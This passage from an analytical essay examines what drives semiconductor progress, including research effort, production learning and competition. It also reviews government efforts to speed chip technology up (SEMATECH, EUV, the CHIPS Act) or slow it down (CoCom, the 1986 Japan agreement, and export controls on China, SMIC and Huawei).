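The more serious challenge concerns the count of researchers. Guzey and colleagues show that four assumptions could turn the 18-fold rise in effort into a fall by half:

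- Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold.
- If half of the remaining work concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold.
- If the most gifted people moved to software and the typical chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears.
- If older, more bureaucratic companies make each researcher half as effective, the effort needed has fallen by half.

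Bloom and colleagues had already tried the first step as one of their alternatives. The others are guesses that Guzey and colleagues chose to show how fragile the number is. Guzey and colleagues think it implausible that the required effort stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues make much the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

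Dividing spending by pay is supposed to correct for talent, since a company that hires weaker researchers should pay them less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay varies enough with talent. If one researcher has four times as many ideas as another but earns only 20 percent more, the correction misses most of the difference. This criticism is fair, and accounting for it could lower the 18-fold figure considerably.

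The point about bureaucracy is different because it explains the fall in productivity instead of removing it. If bureaucracy has made companies slower, they still need more researchers to keep up the pace, and cutting research would still slow them down. But better management could then speed up progress without more money, which the model leaves out. Bloom and colleagues mention the related possibility that established companies spend more of their research budgets on defending their market position. If so, some research could be cut without slowing chip progress.

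There is a similar dispute about the whole economy. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American companies get more patents for their research than they used to, while growth unrelated to patents has weakened. Its data don't single out chips, where progress is measured by a physical count rather than company productivity.

The main weakness of the chip evidence, which none of these objections addresses, is that it doesn't establish cause. Bloom and colleagues compare rising research effort with a growth rate they assume to be constant, and all three hypotheses fit that pattern. The worked cases therefore show what the effort hypothesis implies but don't test it.

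### Military production as a natural experiment

Wright's law raises the same problem of cause, because lower costs also increase production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer looked for a case where something other than price had driven production up and then down again. They chose American military production in the Second World War for *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*

US defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and battlefield needs determined most of the orders. Price was one of the official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 the list no longer included it and began with speed of delivery. Output often fell before the war ended. Ford was making 400 M-20 armored cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer by the following spring, yet the labor hours per car kept falling.

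The three researchers estimated how much of each month's change in cost went with the growth of experience and how much happened regardless:

change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log cumulative production).

The constant a measures outside progress, such as better tools and methods from other industries. The estimate of b gives the saving from each doubling of cumulative production.

| Data | Series | Saving per doubling of production | Share of cost decline from outside progress |
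|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labor for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Prices in War Department contracts | 7 | 7% | 54% |

The average is close to an even split, but it is a rough estimate because the researchers had to estimate how much of each product companies made before the war. Other reasonable estimates could raise the share of outside progress to about 70 percent. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers let each category have its own rate of outside progress, although the margin of error was wide. The labor data gave steadier results.

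American manufacturing became less productive overall even as individual weapons became cheaper to make. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, its output per unit of labor and capital fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. Both can happen if a factory that switches from cars to bombers starts out very inefficient and then improves quickly. A sudden push for more output can therefore speed up learning about one product while disrupting the rest of production.

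The wartime result probably applies best to production within a single node. Wartime manufacturers mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers. For example, the Army froze the design of the B-17 bomber after 134 of the 6,981 in the main series. A fab similarly makes the same chips for years as its yield rises. But Moore's law depends on replacing each node with a better one, and the war offers little evidence about how production affects that process.

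In a 1994 study of DRAM memory chips, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases, but that experience passed readily between companies, even across borders. So limiting output in one country might slow its own factories' progress less than Wright's law suggests, as long as they could learn from production elsewhere.

If an agreement held the yearly output of transistors constant for ten years, the wartime half-and-half split between time and production would put the price at about 1/27 of today's, roughly three years behind the trend. The price would fall to about 1/148 of today's if only time mattered, and to about a fifth if only production did. Nobody knows whether the wartime split is right for chips. The wartime study had no monthly research data for individual products, so some of what it attributes to experience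 or to time may have come from research. The missing data is a more serious problem for chips, where research matters more.

### Rising fab costs and fewer manufacturers

Demand can also affect progress because companies fund research from sales. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011), a study of the processor market from 1993 to 2004, reports that research spending was a fairly constant share of sales, averaging 11 percent at Intel and 20 percent at its smaller rival AMD. If companies keep to such shares, a lasting fall in sales cuts research spending by the same proportion, though they may not cut it during a short slump.

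Chip sales also have to pay for factories. A leading-edge fab cost one or two billion dollars in the mid-1990s and costs around $20 billion or more today. Finer patterns take more processing steps and more expensive machines, and one EUV machine costs well over $100 million. World sales grew less than fourfold between 1995 and 2023, so a new fab now needs a larger share of those sales to pay for itself.

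Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, its owner spreads the cost over five years, and it processes 40,000 wafers a month. The building and machines then add about $8,300 to the cost of each wafer. If the fab runs half empty, they add about $16,700. A company with too few customers therefore has higher costs per wafer than its rivals, even if its engineers are just as good.

This is the main reason so few of the 20 or so manufacturers that made chips at the 130-nanometer node are left. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over AMD's factories, gave up on its 7-nanometer node in 2018. By the mid-2020s, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips in volume.

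An industry with fewer companies may need less total research for the same progress, because 20 manufacturers each have to solve many of the same problems. Concentration may therefore have helped the industry afford the later nodes. But it also means fewer independent attempts at each node, so a deep cut to TSMC's research today could remove a large part of the world's research on the next node.

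### Does competition speed up innovation?

Economists disagree about whether competition helps innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued that large companies with market power innovate more, and Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite. Others expect moderate competition to produce the most innovation. Processors are a good test case because benchmark scores measure innovation directly, and from 1993 to 2004 Intel and AMD sold about 95 percent of the processors in personal computers.

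Goettler and Gordon built a model in which Intel and AMD choose their prices and research spending while customers decide when to upgrade. They fitted it to data on prices, market shares, costs and performance, and then simulated the same market without AMD. In the simulation, Intel's processors improved 4.2 percent faster, but prices were 50 percent higher and consumers lost $12 billion a year overall.

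Intel keeps innovating even without a rival because processors don't wear out. Most buyers already own a computer, so Intel has to compete with the chips it sold them a few years earlier. A monopolist also earns more on every upgrade, which makes a better chip more profitable.

In the model, whether a monopoly innovates faster than competing companies depends on the market. With enough first-time buyers, upgrades would matter less and a monopoly would innovate more slowly than competitors would. Competition also leads to faster innovation if customers care a great deal about quality and little about price, or if a company that has fallen behind can learn a moderate amount from the leader. Innovation was fastest when AMD was shut out of half the market, a case between monopoly and full competition.

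The effect on performance growth is small in any case. Processor performance was doubling about every 21 months, and a 4.2 percent faster rate would shorten that time by less than a month. The effect on prices is much larger, which supports the suspicion that weak competition helped keep Intel's list prices flat after 2010.

Goettler and Gordon's finding comes from a simulation, since Intel never lost AMD as a competitor. It is also about the speed of finished processors, which depends on design as well as manufacturing. Intel and AMD licensed much of each other's technology, so neither could get far ahead. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if one of today's three leading manufacturers dropped out.

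Competition may matter less than the total amount that the remaining companies can spend. If Bloom and colleagues are even roughly right, the steady doubling of transistor counts depended on a steep rise in research, so its steadiness is weak evidence that nobody could have changed the pace. If research budgets had merely stopped growing, the doubling time would have begun to lengthen, probably some years before anyone noticed, so slowing the trend might not have taken a ban or a disaster.

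## Attempts to speed up chip progress

Governments have tried several times to make chips improve faster, but only one attempt was followed by a clear speed-up at the frontier. In the mid-1990s the interval between nodes fell from three years to two, a few years after the American research consortium SEMATECH adopted that goal. SEMATECH probably helped, but growing demand and new competitors in Asia also pushed chipmakers to move faster during that period.

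| Push | Public money | Likely effect on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| US missile and Apollo purchases, 1962–65 | About $110 million of chips | Mass production began perhaps a few years sooner |
| Japan's VLSI project, 1976–80 | About ¥30 billion | Mainly helped Japan catch up |
| VHSIC, 1980–90 | About $1 billion | Little |
| SEMATECH, 1987–96 | Up to $100 million a year | Probably contributed to the two-year cycle |
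| EUV, 1980s–2019 | Small next to private spending | Made later nodes cheaper and easier to reach |
| CHIPS Act, from 2022 | $52.7 billion plus tax credits | Small so far |

### Missiles and the moon

The first big customers for integrated circuits wanted small, reliable electronics and were not trying to speed up chip progress. The Air Force needed a guidance computer for an improved Minuteman missile, and NASA needed one for Apollo. The Apollo computer that flew to the moon used about 2,800 copies of one simple chip. Large orders for one design gave manufacturers a chance to find and remove the causes of defects.

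The economist John Tilton estimated in 1971 that the US government bought all the integrated circuits American companies sold in 1962 and 72 percent, by value, of those they sold in 1965. Over those four years it spent about $110 million on chips, whose average price fell from $50 to about $8. By 1968 the price had fallen to $2.33, and the government's share had dropped to 37 percent because commercial customers could now afford chips.

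Government orders for chips did more to speed up progress than government research funding. The Army and the Air Force each funded a rival way of shrinking circuits, and neither was widely adopted. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit largely with their own money. But few commercial customers would have bought chips at $50 each, so without the government the companies would have had to sell at a loss for years or wait for cheaper manufacturing. That seems likely to have delayed progress by a few years, but a permanently slower pace seems less likely because computer makers had good reasons to switch to chips once prices fell. The government was the main customer during the years covered by Moore's 1965 trend line, so even the start of Moore's law was partly due to government support.

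### Japan's VLSI project and the Pentagon's VHSIC

In the mid-1970s, Japanese computer makers feared that IBM would soon build machines around far denser memory chips. From 1976 to 1980, their government and five companies ran a joint program on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting very many transistors on a chip. The program cost roughly ¥70 billion, or about $300 million at the time, and the government paid about two-fifths. Much of the work was on manufacturing equipment. Within three years of the program's end, Japanese companies held most of the world DRAM market.

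*Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) offers indirect evidence that the VLSI project also advanced the most sophisticated chip technology. With a new node every three years and the usual improvements in memory design, DRAM prices should have fallen by about 30 percent a year, but from 1975 to 1985 they fell by 40 percent a year. Flamm suggests that Japanese companies had made it cheaper to process a wafer, partly by building on the project's work. Over the next nine years, the decline slowed to 20 percent a year.

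However, microprocessor prices fell 37 percent a year from 1975 to 1985, almost as fast as DRAM prices, even though Japan's big gains were in memory. Better equipment might have lowered costs in both markets, but so might something unrelated to the project. Japanese companies were also already investing heavily in memory, and without the project they would probably have entered the market anyway, perhaps somewhat later.

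The Pentagon's program on very high speed integrated circuits (VHSIC) had the narrower aim of developing fast chips for weapons. By the late 1970s the military was a minor customer, and chipmakers had little interest in its special needs. From 1980 to 1990 the Pentagon spent about $1 billion on chips with lines 1.25 micrometers wide at first and 0.5 micrometers later. Commercial memory makers reached similar dimensions at about the same time, and few of the program's chips made it into weapons. Its most lasting product was VHDL, a circuit-description language that designers still use. The most advanced chips would probably have been much the same without VHSIC, because commercial customers, who made up a far larger market, were already paying for smaller transistors.

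### SEMATECH and research spending

The VLSI project influenced American policy more than VHSIC did. US antitrust law discouraged competitors from doing research together until 1984, when Congress relaxed it partly because the Japanese project had worked so well, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*. By 1986 Japan had overtaken the United States in chip sales. A Pentagon advisory board warned in 1987 that the US industry's decline threatened national security, and 14 American companies founded SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology).

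SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid almost half. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 engineers, who worked at its center in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months each. An early priority was to shrink the lines on a chip from 0.8 micrometers to 0.25. But SEMATECH soon turned to helping American makers of chipmaking equipment. Its spending on projects with them rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had strayed from its original purpose.

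American chipmakers regained the lead in market share by the early 1990s. MIT Technology Review (2011) credits SEMATECH, but also a 1986 trade agreement with Japan, a Japanese recession and American companies' move into more lucrative chips. A weaker dollar also helped. However, market share doesn't measure how fast the most advanced chip technology improves.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) addressed a more useful question: whether SEMATECH led its members to spend more on research. It could have raised their spending by committing them to projects that no company would fund alone because rivals would share the benefits, or lowered it by sparing them from repeating one another's work.

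One study compared 71 American companies, six of them SEMATECH members, using data from 1970 to 1993. It controlled for each company's usual research spending, its age, its spending the year before and conditions in the industry that year. Members' research spending was lower than predicted by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales. At the midpoint of 1.4 percent, the difference was about $300 million in 1991, or 9 percent of all research spending by companies in the sample.

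A simple version of their model shows how this could happen without any loss of knowledge. Suppose 14 equal members each pay in 1 percent of sales and the government doubles the money. SEMATECH then does research worth 28 percent of one member's sales. If each dollar of it replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member's total research spending, including its contribution, falls by

28θ − 1 percent of sales.

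A fall of 1.4 percent means that θ is about 0.09. Each member cuts about nine cents from its own research for every dollar SEMATECH spends, so the 14 members together cut about $1.20. On this reading, the subsidy saved the members money and added nothing to the industry's useful research. Research spending would also be a flawed measure of effort, since the members could spend less and learn as much.

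*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) found serious errors in Irwin and Klenow's study. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and one of their estimates was a hundred times too large. When Flamm and Wang corrected it, the effect of membership on research spending was almost zero if every company counted equally, but still about 1.5 percent of sales if larger companies counted for more. Twelve of the study's 71 companies did not make or design semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the margins of error remained very wide. They still thought the data pointed to a modest cut in members' research.

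They also questioned whether shared research must replace private research. If two companies split the cost of preliminary work, each may find it worthwhile to start a further project that it could not have afforded before. Flamm and Wang's strongest evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its members increased their contributions after federal funding ended in 1996. This shows that members found it worth the money, but not that it sped up progress at the frontier.

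### The move to a two-year cycle

SEMATECH adopted a new plan in 1992 under William Spencer, its second chief executive. According to *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009), the plan was meant to cut the time between nodes at members' factories from three years to two. The main tool was the industry roadmap. Flamm knew SEMATECH well but was not a neutral observer, since he had helped shape US policy toward it as a government official and later worked for it as a consultant.

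The public roadmap did not adopt two-year intervals between nodes until its 1997 edition. The 1994 edition still allowed three years per node, but the 250-nanometer node arrived a year ahead of that schedule. This is some evidence against the idea that published dates set the pace, although SEMATECH's members had already agreed on the faster goal among themselves.

Once the pace had risen, the industry found it hard to slow down. The 1999 roadmap called for a return to longer intervals, but the 130-nanometer node arrived in 2001, two years after the previous one. Longer intervals would have spread the high fixed costs over more years of sales, but no company wanted to slow down alone. Flamm concludes that coordination apparently kept the pace higher for more than a decade.

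If the cost of a transistor halves every three years, a fall of 21 percent a year, it drops to a tenth of its starting level in ten years. If it halves every two years, a fall of 29 percent a year, it drops to 1/32, which is less than a third of the cost at the slower rate.

The real gain was smaller, because nodes after 2002 did not fully halve the cost, but it was still large. Intel took nine steps in 19 years, from its 350-nanometer node in 1995 to its 14-nanometer node in 2014. At the old pace of three years per step, it would have reached the 14-nanometer node eight years later, in 2022.

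The effect on computer buyers was smaller. Flamm attributes about half of the late-1990s fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices to cheaper manufacturing. The faster cycle accounts for a sixth to a third of that half, or 8 to 17 percent of the total fall. This estimate leaves out the extra speed of smaller transistors, so the full effect was somewhat larger.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

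Part of the apparent speed-up was Intel catching up. Its factories fell behind after it left the memory business in 1985, and Flamm estimates that by 1991 it was adopting new nodes three years later than memory makers. The gap was one year in 1995 and had closed by 1997. A company that is behind can introduce nodes quickly by using technology that others have already proven, so Intel's record overstates how much the frontier sped up.

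But catching up cannot explain why Intel kept to a two-year pace after 1997, or why the leading companies sped up too. The average time for a 30 percent shrink, measured by when the first company anywhere used each new lithography process, fell from three years between 1969 and 1993 to two years between 1993 and 2005. These dates also limit how much of the speedup SEMATECH could have caused. A plan from 1992 could have affected a node that arrived in 1997, but it probably came too late to have much effect on one that arrived in 1993 or 1994.

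Competition with AMD explains the fall in chip prices better than it explains the pace of new nodes. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially, so prices fell faster than costs. In the late 1990s, the quality-adjusted prices of both microprocessors and DRAM fell by more than 60 percent a year, far more than a two-year node cycle could account for. Using those prices to measure technical progress would therefore greatly overestimate the speed-up. Goettler and Gordon's simulation suggested that Intel would have improved its processors about as fast without AMD.

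Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers may have mattered more, because they put pressure on the whole industry. Korean companies were especially strong in memory, which had long been the first product to use each new node. In the 2004 paper, Flamm names both groups and calls it "far from clear" that SEMATECH and the roadmap alone caused the acceleration.

Booming sales of personal computers could also have sped up chip progress. Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* argues against this, using a model in which Intel buys new equipment once it is sufficiently better than its current equipment. In the model, higher demand might lead Intel to upgrade more often, but each upgrade would then bring a smaller improvement, and the long-run pace would stay the same. The average time between Intel's upgrades fell from 4.35 years in 1971–1989 to 2.10 years in 1990–2000,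 but each upgrade still shrank transistors by about 30 percent, so Pillai concludes that equipment makers had started to innovate faster.

This is good evidence that Intel was not just buying existing machines sooner. But the equipment makers' pace is an input to the model, so the result does not rule out that the computer boom raised that pace. Chipmakers with fast-growing sales had more to spend on machines, and equipment makers had more reason to develop them. The effort hypothesis predicts a speed-up under those conditions, with or without SEMATECH.

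SEMATECH's support for toolmakers only partly fits Pillai's finding. The leading makers of lithography machines in the early 1990s were Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies that got no help from SEMATECH. GCA, an American company that SEMATECH did help, closed in 1993.

All this makes SEMATECH one likely cause among several. It set a specific goal in advance and the industry met it, which is better evidence than exists for most technology programs. But this happened only once, and there was no separate chip industry without a SEMATECH in the 1990s to compare it with. A fair guess is that demand and competition would have shortened the cycle somewhat anyway, and that coordination made it easier for hundreds of suppliers to speed up together.

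The faster cycle ended in 2014, but its benefits to users had declined before then. By Pillai's figures, processor performance grew by 28 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50 percent from 1990 to 2000 and only 23 percent from 2001 to 2008. Heat caused this drop in performance growth, since new nodes were still arriving every two years. The faster cycle may also have made the later slowdown in new nodes start earlier, because the industry reached the dimensions that are hardest to manufacture years sooner.

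### EUV and the search for a new transistor

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than thirty years to develop. EUV light is hard to use because nearly everything absorbs it, including air and glass. An EUV machine therefore works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 percent of the light, so after 11 reflections at most about 2 percent is left (0.7^11 ≈ 0.02). To make enough light, the machine fires a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a hot gas that emits EUV light.

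Researchers in Japan first printed patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s, and Bell Labs and the US national laboratories then began working on the method. When federal support ran out in the mid-1990s, Intel formed a group of companies that paid the laboratories about $250 million to continue. ASML later joined the effort and turned the research into a product. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought 23 percent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion for research on EUV and larger wafers. ASML says it has spent more than €6 billion on EUV research.

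EUV reached volume production about ten years late, despite the 2012 investment by the world's three richest chipmakers. The main obstacle was the light source, which produced roughly 10 watts around 2011. Factories needed about 250 watts to print wafers fast enough to be worth the cost, and ASML did not demonstrate that until 2017. The investment probably shortened the delay.

Without EUV, chipmakers would have kept printing their finest layers in several passes with DUV, at a growing cost per wafer. Nikon and Canon had stopped developing EUV machines, so no company other than ASML was likely to supply one soon. EUV therefore probably prevented a slowdown around 2020 instead of causing a speed-up. The public contribution was small, but it came early, when a product was too far off for most companies to pay for the work.

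A search for a replacement for the silicon transistor was less successful. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) studied the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, through which chip companies and state governments had funded university research since 2005. By 2017, neither the initiative nor anyone else had found a successor. EUV's developers knew what machine they wanted to build, and SEMATECH's members were working on the next version of a process that already worked. Money and coordination may speed up progress much less when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

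### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is by far the largest of these efforts. It provides $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, the amount of aid is unprecedented in the US chip industry.

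Most of the CHIPS Act's money pays for chips to be made in the United States, which doesn't necessarily make chips better. TSMC started production in Arizona around the end of 2024 with a 4-nanometer process, two years after it had begun making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan. Intel began making chips with 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona in 2025, but it had announced 18A a year before the act passed. The act's funding for factories is also only about as much as TSMC alone invested in 2025.

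Research funding is the part of the CHIPS Act most likely to affect the frontier of chip technology, but it has had a poor start. The act called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center where companies and researchers would work together, much as they had at SEMATECH. In August 2025 the Commerce Department reclaimed up to $7.4 billion from the nonprofit meant to run the center.

Even if the government spent all $11 billion effectively over five years, it would add only about 4 percent to the roughly $60 billion a year that American chip companies spend on research. In Bloom and colleagues' model, an increase of that size would bring the trend forward by about two months. Including the rest of the world's research would make the estimated effect smaller. Good coordination could increase the effect of the money, as it may have at SEMATECH.

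The act could matter more by helping Intel continue to develop the most advanced logic chips. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion in unpaid grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Intel is one of only three makers of these chips, and if the stake helps it survive, it can keep developing each new node independently of the other two. Any effect on the most advanced chips would take years to appear, because companies were already developing the 2026 nodes when the act passed.

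## Attempts to slow down chip progress

Governments have tried several times to hold back another country's chip industry, but none has yet tried to slow progress at the frontier, though this has been proposed. The largest attempt is the American-led controls on China. China's best manufacturing process was about four years behind TSMC's when the controls began and is now about six years behind, while TSMC has kept introducing new nodes on schedule. A government can evidently slow one country's progress by denying it machines that very few companies make.

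### The Soviet bloc and Japanese memory chips

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee called CoCom. The restricted goods included fast computers, advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Soviet agencies still obtained many of these through spies and front companies, and Soviet engineers copied successful American designs. Intel introduced its 8086 processor in 1978, and a Soviet copy followed in the first half of the 1980s. In the mid-1980s the CIA estimated the Soviet lag in microelectronics at roughly four to six years, down from ten or more a decade earlier.

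It is hard to tell how much of the lag CoCom caused. Soviet chipmakers had few civilian customers to pay for better products, and their planners had chosen to copy foreign designs. A country that needs five years to copy each chip improves as fast as the leader but stays at least five years behind. The lag also shrank while the controls were in force, a change the CIA attributed to smuggled equipment.

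In East Germany the main problem was cost. The country presented a prototype one-megabit memory chip in 1988, only about two years after Japanese companies had begun selling theirs in volume. But in 1989 its chief planner reported that microelectronics cost several times as much to make there as abroad, and that the state was paying more than 3 billion marks a year to cover the difference. These problems did not affect the frontier, because the Soviet bloc neither supplied the Western chip industry nor bought much from it.

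The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan affected leading producers, since Japanese companies then made most of the world's DRAM. American companies had accused them of selling it below cost. Under the agreement, the US Commerce Department set a minimum US price for each Japanese company, equal to its production cost plus a profit margin. Japan's government also pressed its companies to cut output. DRAM prices had dropped by more than half in 1985, but they stopped falling in 1987 and rose in 1988, when computer makers could not get enough chips. The price floors ended in 1991.

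The agreement affected prices much more than technology. Flamm found that DRAM prices fell 20 percent a year from 1985 to 1994, instead of the usual 30. By the end of that period, memory was 3.3 times as expensive as it would have been at the usual rate of decline. The agreement explains only part of this difference, because the price floors lasted five years and the period began in a slump. New generations of DRAM still arrived about every three years.

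High prices also gave memory makers more to spend on research and fabs. Samsung, then a newcomer, earned back its earlier losses in 1988 and became one of the Korean competitors that may have sped the industry up in the 1990s. A measure that raised chip prices may therefore have slightly sped up progress at the frontier.

### The controls on China

The current controls first targeted individual companies. In May 2019 the United States added Huawei, a Chinese company that makes phones and network equipment and also designs chips, to a list of companies that American firms need a license to supply. A 2020 rule extended the license requirement to chips that foreign fabs make with American equipment, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

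Also in 2019, the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. No EUV machine has entered China since, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Later measures applied to the whole country.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of fast AI chips and of equipment for advanced fabs |
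| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict some of their own machines, and the US tightens its limits on AI chips |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers |
| May 2026 | US guidance confirms that Chinese-owned companies abroad also need licenses for advanced AI chips |
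| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries |

The US export rules of October 2022 restricted equipment for any Chinese fab that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or comparably advanced memory. Americans also needed a license to help such fabs. For AI chips, the rules limited computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia made versions of its chips with slower links to get under the limit, and sold them in China until the 2023 revision restricted them too.

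Enforcement has had similar gaps. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months. According to Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026), lawyers regarded the May 2026 guidance as a clarification, not a new restriction. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explains that the November rule requires data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies to identify who is using their chips. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

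The MATCH Act, a stricter bill still before Congress in early December 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes the Dutch foreign ministry as objecting that each country should set its own export rules. Supporters hope to attach the bill to the annual defense act, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that the Dutch prime minister would appeal to Congress directly.

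### What SMIC can make

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers in several passes with ASML's immersion DUV machines, which focus light more sharply by passing it through water above the wafer. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, and it can still buy some immersion models.

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, an improved version of its 7-nanometer node. Huawei uses it for the Kirin 9030, the processor in its flagship phones since late 2025. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to measure them, reports in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 is still much less dense than the 5-nanometer nodes of TSMC and Samsung. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the top version of the Kirin 9030 performed about as well at launch as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone (cited in Lee 2026, *Can China’s chip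 ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 node at 113 million transistors per square millimeter and expects about 137 million from its successor, N+4. TSMC's 7-nanometer node had about 91 million and its 5-nanometer node about 138 million. Comparing when the two companies reached similar densities gives a rough measure of SMIC's lag.

| SMIC process | Year | When TSMC reached a similar density | Lag |
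|---|---|---|---|
| 14-nanometer | 2019 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 7-nanometer | 2021–22 | 2018 | 3–4 years |
| N+3 | 2025 | about 2019 | 6 years |
| N+4 (expected) | 2028 | 2020 | 8 years |

Until 2022, SMIC kept pace with TSMC or slightly gained on it. Between 2022 and 2028, SMIC is on course to advance about as far as TSMC did in two years. That is a change in the rate of progress, although for one company only. The change is less obvious in transistor density. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030 because TSMC's progress has slowed too, so SMIC can fall further behind in years while the density ratio stays the same.

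Some of the lag would probably exist without controls. GlobalFoundries gave up on its own 7-nanometer node for business reasons, though it was free to buy EUV machines. But SMIC has state support and eager customers, and it began falling behind at about the point where other chipmakers switched to EUV, so the controls are the most likely cause of most of the lag's growth since 2022.

SMIC also throws away many of its chips. *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* (LaPedus) reports one consultant's yield estimates for three Huawei chips of different sizes, which range from 25 to 46 percent on a 7-nanometer-class process and from 15 to 36 percent on a 5-nanometer-class one. If TSMC gets 80 percent from a comparable design and both companies spend the same on a wafer, a yield of 25 percent makes each of SMIC's working transistors 3.2 times as expensive as TSMC's. The consultant's estimates date from 2025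 or earlier, and SMIC does not publish its yields.

The controls have not hurt SMIC's business. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that its revenue rose 36 percent in a year. Chinese designers of AI chips cannot use TSMC, so SMIC has no competition for their orders.

### Huawei's AI chips

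Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's on average. Huawei's 2026 output would therefore have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips compared with 23 million.

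The best of these chips, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap in price-performance is smaller. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as much computing. At the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year, that puts Huawei's customers about three years behind.

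Huawei has adapted its designs to SMIC's low yields. Its 2025 chip used two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. If defects fall at random and 25 percent of the larger dies work, about 43 percent of the smaller ones should work.

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as the immediate limit on Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit for Huawei, and a rough calculation supports this. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimeters, of which about 43 are usable at a 30 percent yield. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make roughly 1.1 million Ascend 950 chips, each with two dies, which would require about 4,000 wafers a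 month. SMIC should be able to supply these even after making phone chips and serving 15 other designers.

High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. Huawei plans to fit half of its 2026 chips with a slower kind of memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The 2024 restriction on memory may so far have limited China's supply of AI chips more than the better-known restrictions on lithography.

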